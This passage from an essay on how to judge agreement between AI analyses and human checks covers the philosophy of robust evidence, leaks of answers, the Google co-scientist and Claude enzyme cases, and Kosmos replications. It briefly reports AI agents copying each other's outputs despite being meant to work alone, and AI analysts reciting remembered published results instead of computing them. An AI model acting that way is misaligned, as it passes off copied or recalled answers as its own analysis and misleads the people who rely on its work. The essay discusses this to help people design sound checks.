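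Weisberg holds that the agreement supports a conditional statement. Other things being equal, if the prey's growth rate mostly controls the number of predators, and the predators' death rate mostly controls the number of prey, then a general pesticide will favour the prey. The most reliable way to find out whether a real population meets the condition is to observe it. Agreement between an AI system and a human team likewise supports a conditional statement, such as "if these cell lines are correctly labelled and typical of breast cancer, the gene predicts the response", but doesn't test whether the condition is true.

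### One reliable method or several

Robert Hudson makes a more radical objection. In *Seeing Things* (Hudson, 2014), he argues that scientists should draw their conclusions from the most reliable single method available and can ignore less reliable ones. He calls this reliable process reasoning and claims that scientists reason this way in practice, even in cases that philosophers cite as examples of robustness.

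One of Hudson's cases is the mesosome, a structure that biologists in the 1950s and 1960s thought they had found in bacteria. Stegenga and Menon report that researchers saw it with both electron and light microscopes, after preserving the bacteria in several ways, and reported seeing it in living cells. Biochemists purified mesosomes and tried to work out what they did. Most scientists now think that preparing the samples created them. The methods had looked different but relied on a shared preparation technique, and new ways of preserving bacteria helped reveal the mistake. On Hudson's reading, the scientists gave more weight to one method they considered more reliable than to the number of methods that agreed.

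In a review of *Seeing Things*, Stegenga objects that ignoring weaker methods throws away evidence. Suppose a small randomised trial finds that a drug lowers the risk of death by 2%, and ten large studies of a less reliable type find that it raises the risk by 1%. A doctor would be unwise to consider only the trial. Likewise, when a human team checks an AI analysis and gets a contrary result, that is a reason to find out why the results differ, even if the AI's method is the better one.

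Hudson's advice is still useful for deciding where to direct effort. If a laboratory has a well-tested pipeline with a known error rate, running the data through it may be more useful than asking three more teams to improvise an analysis. He also recommends what he calls targeted testing, which means looking for independent evidence that can distinguish between particular possibilities. Schupbach later developed a similar account.

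The review also discusses what agreement is supposed to confirm. Hudson usually treats it as evidence that the methods are reliable, while most philosophers treat it as evidence for the thing observed. Agreement can support both, but when a human team obtains the same estimate as an AI system from the same data, it supports the claim that the AI can analyse such data correctly more than it supports the claim about nature.

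### What kind of independence the argument needs

Stegenga and Menon distinguish two meanings of independence that are often confused. Methods have *ontic independence* if they rely on different materials, instruments or theories, as light and electron microscopes do. Methods have *conditional probabilistic independence* if each supports the hypothesis and their results meet the condition described earlier for multiplying likelihood ratios.

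Ontic independence does not guarantee the other kind. In their example, a detective has a list of murder suspects, half of whom come from La Jolla. The murderer left a blond hair and a trace of type A blood, and testing hair has almost nothing in common with testing blood. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% for each feature among the others. Each clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33%.

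Two positive verdicts on the same dataset can undermine each other. For example, the AI system might find an effect only in samples from one hospital, while the human team finds it only in samples from another. Both would report that the data support the hypothesis, but their detailed results would show that neither hospital's samples have an effect under both analyses.

Stegenga and Menon add that a shared assumption does harm only if there is a real chance it is wrong. Two microscopes can both rely on the theory of light waves without weakening the evidence from their agreement, because nobody seriously doubts the theory. In a human check, then, a shared statistics library with a long record of use is less worrying than a shared file of hand-typed sample labels.

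A shared weak point does not make the conclusion false, either. In 1944, Oswald Avery and two colleagues presented six kinds of evidence that DNA was the substance that could pass inherited traits from one type of bacteria to another. Critics replied that all six used the same purified extract, which might have contained up to 5% protein, and that this protein could be the true cause. The criticism was fair because the six results did not rule this out, but DNA was the right answer.

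Stegenga and Menon argue that even with conditional independence, agreement guarantees only some increase in support. They also argue that scientists can seldom be sure the condition holds, which is a problem for a checker because the argument for agreement depends on it.

### Schupbach's answer: count the rivals that a check excludes

Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, proposes judging each new method by which other explanations of a result it can rule out, rather than by its independence. His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown noticed that pollen grains in water were constantly moving. His grains were unusually large and cylindrical, so he wondered whether their shape was responsible, but pollen from other plants moved too. He considered a sexual drive in pollen and then a vital force in living matter, but finally saw the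 same motion in powdered minerals. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting, and Perrin eventually concluded that the cause had to be movement within the liquid itself.

Brown's experiments were far from independent. Many used the same liquid and the same way of suspending the particles, and if either had caused the motion, those experiments would all have misled him. They were still good evidence, because each probably would not have shown the motion if a particular rival explanation had been true. Testing a tenth kind of pollen would have added almost no evidence, since the earlier kinds had already excluded the rivals it could exclude.

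Schupbach sets out the conditions for a new result to confirm a hypothesis *H* in this way:

- *H* explains the results so far, and so does a rival *H*′.
- *H* and *H*′ compete, so that the results give us reason to accept at most one of them.
- Given the results so far, *H* strongly explains why the new method would produce the same result, and *H*′ strongly explains why it would not.
- The new method does produce the result.

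He measures how strongly a hypothesis *h* explains an outcome *e* with the formula

[P(*h* | *e*) − P(*h* | not *e*)] / [P(*h* | *e*) + P(*h* | not *e*)]

where P(*h* | *e*) is the probability of *h* given *e*. The score runs from −1 to 1. A score near 1 means that *h* makes the outcome almost certain, and a score near −1 means that it makes the opposite almost certain.

If *H* and *H*′ cannot both be true, the gain from a successful check is roughly

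P(*H* | *E* and *N*) / P(*H* | *E*) ≈ [P(*H*)P(*E* | *H*) + P(*H*′)P(*E* | *H*′) + P(*C*)P(*E* | *C*)] / [P(*H*)P(*E* | *H*) + P(*C*)P(*E* and *N* | *C*)]

Here *E* stands for the earlier results, *N* for the new one, and *C* for all remaining explanations. The rival's term appears in the numerator but not the denominator, because the new result has practically eliminated the rival. The gain is therefore large if the rival was plausible to begin with and explained the earlier results well, but small if the rival was never plausible.

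Explanations can also compete when both could be true. A gene might predict how cells respond in general, and the sample might also be unrepresentative. But an unrepresentative sample could explain the AI's result on its own, so until someone rules out sampling bias, the result gives little reason to believe that the gene predicts the response in general.

### Applying the account to a human reanalysis

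In practice, a checker has to judge whether the human team would probably have failed to find the effect if a given rival explanation were true. The answer varies a great deal between rivals.

| Rival explanation of the AI's result | Would a separate analysis of the same data probably fail to find the effect? |
|---|---|
| The AI invented a number or made a coding slip | Yes |
| The effect appears only with an unusual statistical model | Only if the human team chose a different model |
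| Samples processed on different days differ for technical reasons | Only if the human team looked for this and corrected for it |
| Someone mislabelled samples before either side received the file | No, unless the team noticed |
| The sample is biased | No |
| The pattern arose by chance in this dataset | No |

In an invented example, an AI system reports that a gene predicts a response. After seeing the report, a checker thinks there is a 40% chance that the relation is real, a 20% chance that a coding slip produced it, a 30% chance that a biased sample did, and a 10% chance of something else. A human team reanalysing the same data would find the relation with probability 0.9 if it is real, 0.05 if the AI made a coding slip, 0.9 if the sample is biased, and 0.5 otherwise. Running the AI's unchanged code on a new, unbiased sample would instead reproduce the relation with probability 0.9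 if the AI made a coding slip, and only 0.05 if the original sample was biased.

| Explanation | After the AI's report | Human team agrees, same data | AI's code agrees, new sample | Both checks agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real relation | 40% | 52% | 60% | 87% |
| Coding slip | 20% | 1% | 30% | 2% |
| Biased sample | 30% | 39% | 2% | 4% |
| Something else | 10% | 7% | 8% | 7% |

The human team's agreement almost rules out the coding slip as an explanation. It also raises the probability of the biased sample from 30% to 39%, because agreement was just as likely under a biased sample as under a real relation. The two explanations differ in the same way on Schupbach's measure. If the human team had failed to find the effect, the coding slip would have scored 0.95 as an explanation of that failure, and the biased sample −0.60.

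If a second human team also agreed, the probability of a real relation would rise only from 52% to 55%. Agreement from more teams could not raise it above 57%, which is the limit from the earlier calculation expressed differently. The two checks in the table work well together because each rules out possibilities that the other does not.

The value of a reanalysis also depends on how likely the AI was to make a coding slip. If the checker had put the probability of a slip at 2% instead of 20%, and kept the other explanations in the same proportions, the human team's agreement would have raised the probability of a real relation only from 49% to 53%. As AI systems get better at writing analysis code, agreement on the same data will therefore add less, even if the human teams are just as careful.

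Schupbach's account works best when people can list the plausible rivals, because a flaw that nobody has thought of stays hidden in the category of "something else". It also requires success to be nearly certain if the hypothesis is true and nearly impossible if the rival is true. Real checks fall short of this because a human team can easily miss a real effect. Stegenga and Menon defend probabilistic independence as a good description of one form of independent evidence, but they agree with Schupbach that it does not explain why people find agreement so persuasive. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, examines the limits of Schupbach's account for theoretical models. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, say the value of robustness as evidence is contested.

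For a human check of an AI analysis, though, Schupbach's question is easier to answer than whether the two analyses are independent. A checker can seldom estimate how correlated two sets of errors are, but can usually say whether a reanalysis would have exposed a swapped column. Writing down the rival explanations before the human team starts also prevents anyone from deciding afterwards that the agreement ruled out whatever worried them.

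### Hypotheses from an opaque system

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), Eamon Duede argues that scientists can safely take hypotheses from a large neural network, even though nobody can follow how it gets from its input to its output, if they justify those hypotheses by other means. Some philosophers worry that this opacity means science cannot rely on AI. Duede responds with an old distinction between discovering a hypothesis and justifying it. A scientist can get a good idea from a dream, for example, because the dream is not part of the evidence for it.

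In one of his examples, from knot theory, a neural network learned to predict one property of a knot from several others that seemed unrelated to it. Mathematicians examined which properties mattered most to the prediction, formed a conjecture and eventually proved a theorem. The proof uses neither the network nor the knots it was trained on, so a flaw in either would not affect whether the theorem is true.

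A human reanalysis of the same dataset meets only part of Duede's condition. The team does its own calculation, so its justification no longer depends on the AI's reasoning. With a system like Kosmos, which links its claims to code, people could already inspect the calculation, but not the system's reasons for pursuing one hypothesis over another. However, the team's justification still depends on the data that suggested the hypothesis. If the AI found a gene by searching those data, as Kosmos may have found *CDO1*, the reanalysis cannot rule out that the search picked out a chance pattern.

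Where the idea came from therefore matters more than Duede's distinction might suggest. If the AI proposed the gene after reading papers and never saw the dataset, a human analysis of that dataset is a genuine test, provided the papers were not based on it. The same human analysis, with the same code and the same result, is much weaker evidence if the AI found the gene by searching the dataset. Duede's argument still holds, because he asks for justification by other means, and reanalyzing the same data only partly meets that requirement.

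### Narrowing the methods and viewpoints in science

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warn that reliance on AI could produce scientific "monocultures", in which researchers favour the questions and methods that suit AI tools, and the tools displace the variety of viewpoints that different people bring. Such a science might be productive but more vulnerable to error. Messeri and Crockett also think that scientists could fail to notice this narrowing, because they might believe they were exploring every testable hypothesis when they were exploring only those that AI can test.

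Whether a separate human team provides a useful check depends on what it does differently from the AI system. Suppose the AI system uses a standard correction for technical differences between batches of samples, and the correction creates false effects in data of this kind. A human team that asks an AI assistant for advice, or learned the same correction from the same textbooks, will probably apply it too. The two analyses will then agree on whether the data support the hypothesis, on the direction of the effect and perhaps on its size, but their agreement will not rule out the faulty correction as the cause. If AI tools make methods more uniform, such agreement will become more common but rule out fewer alternative explanations.

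Sharing a dataset also limits what both analyses can find. If nobody recorded the patients' diets, neither the AI nor the human analysts can discover that diet explains the effect, however different their training and methods.

Messeri and Crockett describe a risk of narrowing but do not measure how far it has gone, though researchers can measure how varied AI analyses are. Narrowing can also happen without AI. It happened among the group-selection modellers, and having people on both sides of the argument did not help, because they disagreed about the conclusion but shared the assumptions that produced it. A human team that distrusts AI could be in the same position. Its agreement can rule out a faulty standard method only if the team also tries a method that does not depend on the same assumption. A team with exactly the same training as everyone else is enough to rule out a simple coding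 error.

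## Finding out whether either side already had the other's answer

Two sides can make the same mistake without any contact, as the group-selection modellers did. They can also agree because one had already seen the other's answer. A leak is any way this could have happened. An AI system may have learned the human team's result from a paper in its training data, or the human team may have read the AI's report before choosing a statistical model. A leak can pass on a right answer as easily as a wrong one, so agreement may add no evidence even when both sides are correct.

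### How much a possible leak matters

In the gene example, the AI's positive verdict raised the probability of the hypothesis to 31%, and an independent human team's agreement raised it to 64%. Suppose there is a probability *q* that the team knew the AI's verdict and simply repeated it. A team that does this will agree whether the hypothesis is true or false, so the likelihood ratio of its agreement falls to

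[*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.8] / [*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.2]

| Probability of a leak | Likelihood ratio of the team's agreement | Probability of the hypothesis afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 64% |
| 10% | 2.9 | 57% |
| 25% | 2.1 | 49% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 40% |
| 100% | 1 | 31% |

A checker doesn't have to prove that no leak occurred. Getting the probability down to 10% keeps most of the value of the agreement.

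A match is also evidence of a leak. Suppose a checker initially puts the chance of a leak at 5%, and the two sides would reach the same answer 20% of the time without one. After a match, the probability of a leak is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2), or about 21%. If the answer is a detailed mechanism that both sides would reach only 1% of the time without a leak, the probability rises to 84%. People tend to be most impressed by very specific matches, which are also the ones where ruling out a leak matters most. The 1% is hard to estimate, though, because two good scientists may both find an answer that looks odd to outsiders if the evidence points strongly to it.

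### Where leaks come from

A language model may be able to recall a result that was public before its training cutoff, the date up to which its training text was collected. Some AI analysts have reported a remembered published result when they were supposed to calculate one. A checker should find the earliest public version of the result, which could be a preprint, a thesis, a conference abstract or a note deposited with the dataset, and compare its date with the cutoff. The checker can also test for recall directly by asking the model the question many times without the data. If it often gives the right answer, its later analysis of the data adds little. Another direct test is to give the model a copy of the dataset with the outcome column shuffled. If it still reports the published effect, it can't be getting that effect from the data.

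**Papers that the system received or found.** The check is to list every file that people supplied and every document that the system opened. Kosmos's developers reported that it did not access the relevant manuscripts during its runs, but this doesn't address whether the answer could have been in its training data. Someone who knows the field also has to read the listed papers and work out how large a step was left, because a paper can contain most of an answer without stating it.

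**Private conversations with the model.** Scientists use chatbots to write code and draft papers, so an unpublished result can be on a developer's servers long before anyone else sees it. Whether it can reach a later model through training depends on the account. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* explains that the company uses chats and coding sessions to improve its Claude models if the user has allowed it, after separating them from the user's identity. This protects the user's privacy but leaves the scientific result in the text. Anthropic rules out training on chats from commercial plans, such as team accounts. Anyone checking for this kind of leak therefore needs to know which plan the scientist had, how they had set the training option, and when the chats took place. An assistant that remembers earlier chats, or a project folder that colleagues share, could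 also pass on a result without any training.

A prompt can hint at the answer if its writer already knows the result. The writer's choices of question, dataset and background can each narrow the possible answers, even if the writer is trying to be fair. To check for this, a third party can show the prompt to a few specialists who do not know the result and ask for their best five guesses. If most of them name the right mechanism, the prompt and general knowledge were enough to suggest it.

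Human analysts may already know the machine's result when they start. Nusrat and Nusrat disclosed that they knew what Kosmos had reported, but it is harder to spot an analyst who heard the result at a meeting or saw a press release. Knowing the result can bias even an analyst who doesn't intend to copy it, because one whose first estimate is far from it will look for errors, and one whose estimate is close will probably stop looking. Dates on code and messages help establish what analysts knew, as does a written statement from each of what they had heard before starting.

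### The bacterial gene-transfer case

In February 2025 Google announced its AI co-scientist, a system in which several language-model agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. One of its best-known tests used an unpublished result from the laboratories of José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London.

The result concerned phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a capsid, the shell that holds its DNA, and a tail that attaches to particular kinds of bacteria. Bacterial chromosomes can contain stretches of DNA called capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands, or cf-PICIs. These make their own capsids but not their own tails, and travel from cell to cell as virus-like particles. Closely related cf-PICIs are found in different bacterial species, which was puzzling because a given tail usually attaches to only a narrow range of bacteria.

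In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (*Cell*, 2025), Gottweis, Penades and colleagues describe asking the system how cf-PICIs could spread across bacterial species, a question that had taken years to resolve experimentally. Its top-ranked hypothesis, that cf-PICIs hijack tails from diverse phages and so reach more hosts, matched what the experiments had already confirmed. The researchers also assessed the other four hypotheses in its top five, some of which led to new lines of research in their laboratories. They conclude that AI can be a "creative engine" as well as a computational tool.

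Penadés told the BBC he was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and the company said no. That answer covers only his private files. *New Scientist* reported in March 2025 that the system had been given a paper that Penadés's team published in 2023. Its title already describes a family of these islands that "only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature". The team thought then that an island could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell, and later discovered that it can also use tails from outside the cell. *New Scientist* concluded that the system had been given everything it needed, and suggested that it might have succeeded by missing the apparent limitation that held the researchers back. Penadés told the magazine that everything had already been published in separate pieces, which the system put together.

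The 2023 paper therefore supplied the idea of stealing tails. The system still had to propose that the tails come from a variety of phages and that this explains the spread between species. The team had apparently not taken this step when it wrote the 2023 paper, though it looks short in hindsight because the question was about crossing between species and tails largely determine which species a phage can enter.

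The match is reasonable evidence that the system can combine published findings and rank the right combination first. It is poor evidence that the system did in days what took the laboratories years, because they spent much of that time on experiments that the system did not do. The match also adds very little to the case for the mechanism, which rests on those experiments, and they would be just as convincing wherever the system had ranked the idea.

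Gottweis and colleagues also compared the system with other language models, which helps to show how hard it was to reach the answer from the papers. If ordinary chatbots given the same papers usually reach the same answer, the papers already contained most of it. Running the same system without the 2023 paper would be more informative, as would asking microbiologists from outside the team to answer from exactly the material the system had.

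### The enzyme case

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had made a discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". In the technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe a search for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins.

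*Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), from the AI news site Recul, describes the search, in which about 950 Claude agents worked for roughly 21 hours. The agents collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20 of them. One family came from jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes. Beside the gene for the enzyme were a partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 nucleotides (DNA letters) long. The layout resembles the repeats in CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a well-known gene-editing tool. Anthropic's scientists named the family ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. In their laboratory, the repeats produced separate short RNA molecules when a phage infected *Staphylococcus* bacteria. The system's function in the phage is unknown.

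Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), a blog post by Bot Mutiny, quotes his interview with the *New York Times*. Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022, and his team nicknamed them "jumbotrons". He said they had known about the repeats for more than a year, and he told CNN, "It is essentially the same finding." The team had published none of this, but they regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it. According to Recul, which cites CNN, his private Claude account included drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems.

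#### What Mestre alleges and what Anthropic denies

Mestre has raised the possibility that his team's information helped to train later versions of Claude. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026), a Turkish news agency's report of the *Times* interview, he sees the main question as whether Claude reached the result by its own reasoning or was partly guided by his team's work. He does not claim that Anthropic deliberately took the work, and he told CNN that he could not demonstrate it. He finds it more plausible that the search involved much more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies. Some coverage goes further than he does, such as the Turkish newspaper Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), whose headline refers to a claim of a "stolen scientific discovery".

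Anthropic replied that it is not aware of any earlier published work describing the ART system, and that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts". It also said that its molecular biology team has no access to such transcripts, which would rule out a scientist reading Mestre's chats and steering the search towards his enzymes.

The second part goes further than Anthropic's general policy, which allows training on chats if the user has agreed. The two are compatible if Anthropic used no such chats for the model that ran the search. Outsiders can't check this, but an auditor with access to the training data could. The auditor might search for the nickname "jumbotron" near "reverse transcriptase", a combination unlikely to come from anyone outside Mestre's circle.

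The denial does not rule out a partial leak through published work. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier studies had identified the reverse transcriptase itself, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that a Stanford team had found a system similar in some ways. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes and the University of California, San Francisco, told the *Times* that "Many of us know about these systems". If he is right, several groups were already close to this result, which makes an independent match more likely, a leak less likely, and the discovery less remarkable.

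Bot Mutiny quotes the technical report on how much humans directed the work. The search ran "without human intervention", but afterwards "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". The claim of autonomy therefore covers at most the search. Ilya Finkelstein, of the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

#### What the transcripts can settle

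Yoon and colleagues report that session transcripts show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats. One agent called the DNA "spectacular" and wrote that it could see the repeats "by eye". They attribute this recognition to signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. This favours Anthropic's version, since a model that can spot repeats in general would not need Mestre's notes to see these.

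The transcripts are weaker evidence about an earlier step, when the agents chose which of the 3,500 candidates were interesting enough to pursue. Something learned in training could have made this family seem more promising without any agent mentioning why. A better test would be to rerun the selection with a model trained before Mestre's team discussed the repeats with Claude. If the older model also picks the family, the chats were not needed to select it. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because an older model may just be less capable.

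If Claude wrote some of the code that revealed the repeats to Mestre's team, his result also depended partly on Claude. The two findings would then not be independent, even if nothing from his account ever reached a later model. The team's dated code and chat logs could show what it knew before it asked Claude.

#### What the agreement would mean

| Version of events | What the match adds about the repeats | What it suggests about Claude |
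|---|---|---|
| Claude and Mestre's team found the repeats separately | A second search noticed the same feature, although faults in any sequence records they both used would affect both | It can pick an unusual feature out of a very large database with little guidance |
| The model learned of the repeats from Mestre's chats | Nothing beyond Mestre's own analysis | It can use what a scientist told it, which is no evidence of discovery |
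| Published work and expert direction brought the search close | Some support, depending on how much was left to find | It can do much of the searching when experts set it up well |

None of these versions casts much doubt on the repeats themselves, since anyone with the DNA sequences can check for them. Anthropic's infection experiment is also new evidence that the repeats are active, regardless of how Claude noticed them. The agreement matters mainly for judging who deserves credit and what Claude can do alone.

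None of the versions reveals the system's function, either. The biologist Lucas Harrington argued in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, includes his post. The match would be much more impressive if Claude and Mestre had separately worked out the same function.

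Mestre has since said he is stopping all use of Claude. Anthropic's scientists posted a preprint on 11 October, which makes their evidence easier to examine. Mestre's work was still unpublished in mid-October, so outsiders could not compare the two findings in detail to judge whether they were "essentially the same".

### Copying among AI agents

Answers can also leak between analysts who are supposed to be working alone. In trial runs for *When AI Analysts Disagree*, agents found and copied each other's outputs. Nobody had told them to cooperate, but they could access each other's files, and copying was one way to finish the task.

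For the main pilot, Ruijiang Gao and Steven Xiao ran 100 isolated agents on one version of Claude and 50 on another, and gave them all the same stock-market data. The agents first worked alone, then revised their work after written reviews by AI, and revised it again after seeing the five top-rated reports. The pilot cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours. The human study it imitated had used 164 research teams and the equivalent of 27 years of work.

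In the first stage, the agents' results often differed, mostly because they used different measures. For trading volume, the middle half of their estimates of the yearly trend spanned 10.7 percentage points. Once Gao and Xiao separated the agents that measured volume in dollars from those that counted shares, that range fell to 0.25 points or less within each group. For market efficiency, two ways of calculating the same kind of measure gave typical trends in opposite directions, +1.6% and −0.6% a year. The two versions of Claude tended to use different measures, and together the agents tried a narrower range of methods than human teams do.

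The reviews left the spread of estimates almost unchanged. Many of the agents' choices were defensible, so reviewers may often have had no good reason to demand a change, though the agents may also have ignored good advice. Seeing the top-rated reports brought the estimates close together, but some differences remained. Gao and Xiao attribute this convergence largely to imitation rather than further analysis.

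In the final reports, 150 analysts agree closely on the size of several effects, but their agreement provides little more evidence than the few reports they had copied. Only the first-stage results show how much the analysts disagreed when they worked alone, so those are the ones to use when judging how firm a conclusion is.

The pilot used only AI agents, all from one company, on one dataset, and human analysts may not imitate a highly rated report as readily. Even so, it suggests that in a human check, both sides should record their answers before either sees the other's report. They can then exchange criticisms and full reports and revise their work, but the evidence from agreement comes from the first answers. The revised answers help explain why the two sides differed.

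### Safeguards

A human check can use four main safeguards, and each of them leaves some routes open.

| Route | Sealed, dated answers | Isolated machines | Saved transcripts | Data newer than the training cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published results in training data | No | No | Sometimes | Yes, for results from the new data |
| Papers supplied or found by search | No | Yes for searches, no for supplied papers | Yes | Partly |
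| Private chats with the model | No | Only if they block shared memory and files | Sometimes | Yes, for results from the new data |
| A prompt that hints at the answer | No | No | Yes, if they include the full prompt | No |
| Humans who saw the machine's result first | Yes, if they seal before the machine reports | Partly | No | No |

**Sealed and dated answers** show that each side committed itself before it could see the other's result. The simplest method is for both sides to send their estimates, verdicts and code to someone with no stake in the outcome, who releases everything at once. Another is to publish a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, so anyone who receives the file later can confirm that the team had it when the hash was published. If the answer is just "supported" or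 "not supported", an outsider could hash both and see which matches, unless the team adds a line of random characters to the file first.

A research team can do the same with a discovery it isn't ready to publish. If Mestre's team had posted the hash of a dated description of the repeats, it could now reveal the description and prove when it was written. This would settle priority but not whether Claude had learned of the result. Sealing also works only if each team commits to a single answer, because a team that seals "supported" and "not supported" separately can reveal whichever is convenient.

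**Isolated machines** stop a system from looking up existing answers while it works. Each agent needs its own storage, with no access to other agents' files or to saved memories from earlier sessions. Internet access should be off, or limited to documents that existed before a fixed date. If the system relies on reading papers, blocking all searches means the check tests a weaker system than the one people will use. Human analysts need similar isolation, because asking the same AI model for help would expose them to much of what the isolation was meant to keep out.

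Saved transcripts should include the full prompt, every file the system opened, every search, all the code and the time of each step. A checker can then see whether the answer appeared before the calculation that was supposed to produce it. If a system names *CDO1* in its first message and only later computes the correlations, it probably did not get the idea from the data. The opposite order is only weak evidence that the idea came from the data, since a model can use something it remembers without writing it down. The system should save transcripts where neither side can edit or delete them.

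**Data newer than the training cutoff** are the best protection against remembered results. If a laboratory makes its measurements after a model's training has ended, no paper about those measurements can be in the training data. The cutoff must be the date of the last training of any kind, because developers often continue to adjust a model after the main training run. Even with new data, the answer may be predictable from earlier work. If earlier papers claimed that a gene predicts the response to radiation, a model could predict the same result in a new set of cell lines and choose its analysis accordingly. Where possible, the question should be one whose answer nobody could have guessed from earlier work, such as how large the effect will be in an untested cell type.

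## Tracing the data, software and assumptions that both sides share

Sealed answers and isolated machines can stop one side from copying the other, but both sides can still start from the same faulty file. To find where this could happen, a checker can trace each side's conclusion back to the original measurements and compare the two routes.

### Writing down the steps

The checker starts from the exact claim on which the two sides agree and works backwards. If both say that a gene predicts the response to radiation, the checker asks each side which number in its own analysis supports this, which script calculated that number, which table the script read, how the laboratory turned its measurements into that table, and where the samples came from.

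The checker then marks every step as shared, different or unknown, and treats the unknown ones as shared until someone checks them. Some steps are quick to mark, because two input files with the same hash are identical and most code lists the packages it uses. But different hashes don't prove that the data differ, since saving a table in another format changes the file's hash but not the data.

For each shared step, the checker names a specific error and asks whether it could have produced this result, because a general concern that the data may be biased is too vague to investigate. For example, the checker can look in the instrument's log to see whether the laboratory measured the treated samples on Monday and the untreated ones on Tuesday.

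| Step | What to write down | An error that both sides could inherit |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | How people chose the patients, animals or devices, and which ones they left out | The effect exists only in this unusual group |
| Instrument | The machine, its calibration, and the order and dates of the measurements | A drift in the machine looks like a difference between groups |
| Cleaning | Who removed, filled in or rescaled values, and how | Rescaling creates a pattern that the raw data lack |
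| Reference database | Its name, version and known faults | Genes, compounds or species get the wrong names |
| Software defaults | Packages, versions, and settings that nobody changed | Both programs silently drop the same incomplete records |
| Statistical conventions | Thresholds, corrections, and what counts as a separate observation | Treating 1,000 cells from one mouse as 1,000 mice makes chance look like an effect |
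| Wording of the question | Who wrote it and what they already knew | The question steers both sides towards the same comparison |
| Background theory | What each side expected and which papers it relied on | Both interpret an ambiguous result in the same way |

The items in the last two rows are easy to overlook because they may leave no file to compare. The group-selection modellers made a mistake of the kind in the last row.

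### Three human findings that Kosmos reproduced

The technical report on Kosmos, by Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), describes three runs in which the system reached conclusions similar to those of human scientists who had already analysed the same data. In each case, at least one scientist from the original study also worked on the Kosmos project. These scientists already knew the human findings when they supplied and prepared the data, designed the case studies and helped to evaluate whether Kosmos had matched those findings.

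#### Cooled mouse brains

Aizad Kamal, Eric Landsness and colleagues activated certain neurons in mice, which made the animals cool into a state resembling hibernation and protected their brains from injury. They then measured metabolites, the small molecules that cells make and use, in 17 brains. Six came from mice that had cooled, five from mice with the same neurons activated but kept in a warm enclosure that prevented cooling, and six from controls. They had excluded any animal whose temperature fell by less than 3°C in a preliminary test.

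Kosmos received a table of normalised values. The scientists' software had already detected and aligned the peaks in the instrument's output and identified the compound behind each one. This preparation could matter a great deal, since Mitchener and colleagues mention that preliminary runs for this case gave different results depending on how people had preprocessed the data. Kosmos's objective was to find metabolic changes that might explain why activating the neurons protected the brain only if the mouse cooled, so Kosmos took one of the study's main results as given.

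The manuscript was unpublished at the time of the run, and Rodriques and Hinks say in their announcement of Kosmos that the preprint appeared afterwards. Both sides concluded that cooling mainly changed the metabolism of nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and that the brains were probably recycling them. Their estimates of how much the top 15 metabolites had changed were almost identical, with an *R*² of 0.998, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a straight line.

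#### Perovskite solar cells

Perovskites are crystals that can turn light into electricity, but small changes in the air during manufacture affect how well the solar cells work. Tianran Liu, Nicky Evans and colleagues built chambers to control the air while they spread a liquid film and then heated it (annealing). Kosmos received their sensor readings, the raw electrical measurements and a summary table.

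According to the data description, Kosmos had previously miscalculated one performance measure and was to use the human values whenever its own differed, unless it could identify the cause. This instruction may have corrected a real mistake, but it also removed a chance for the two sides to disagree.

Liu's preprint came out after the training cutoff of the models in Kosmos, and the system did not open it. Both analyses found that humidity during annealing was the most important single factor, and that cells failed above about 60 grams of water per cubic metre of air. Mitchener and colleagues compared figures and trends but gave no overall number for how closely the results matched.

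The two sides used different statistical models, so the conclusion about humidity probably doesn't depend on the quirks of either one. But both relied on data that Liu's team had collected by having a program choose the conditions for each round of manufacturing, using earlier results to search for better cells. Such a search usually produces few cells under conditions that look unpromising, so both models may have had too little data to make reliable predictions about the same conditions.

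Kosmos also reported a new finding, that the cells' current fell as solvent vapour increased during the first step. Mitchener and colleagues say that the researchers later validated this independently. However, their plot shows a straight line fitted to a subset of the cells, so the validation looks like a reanalysis of the same cells rather than a test on new ones.

#### Neural connectivity

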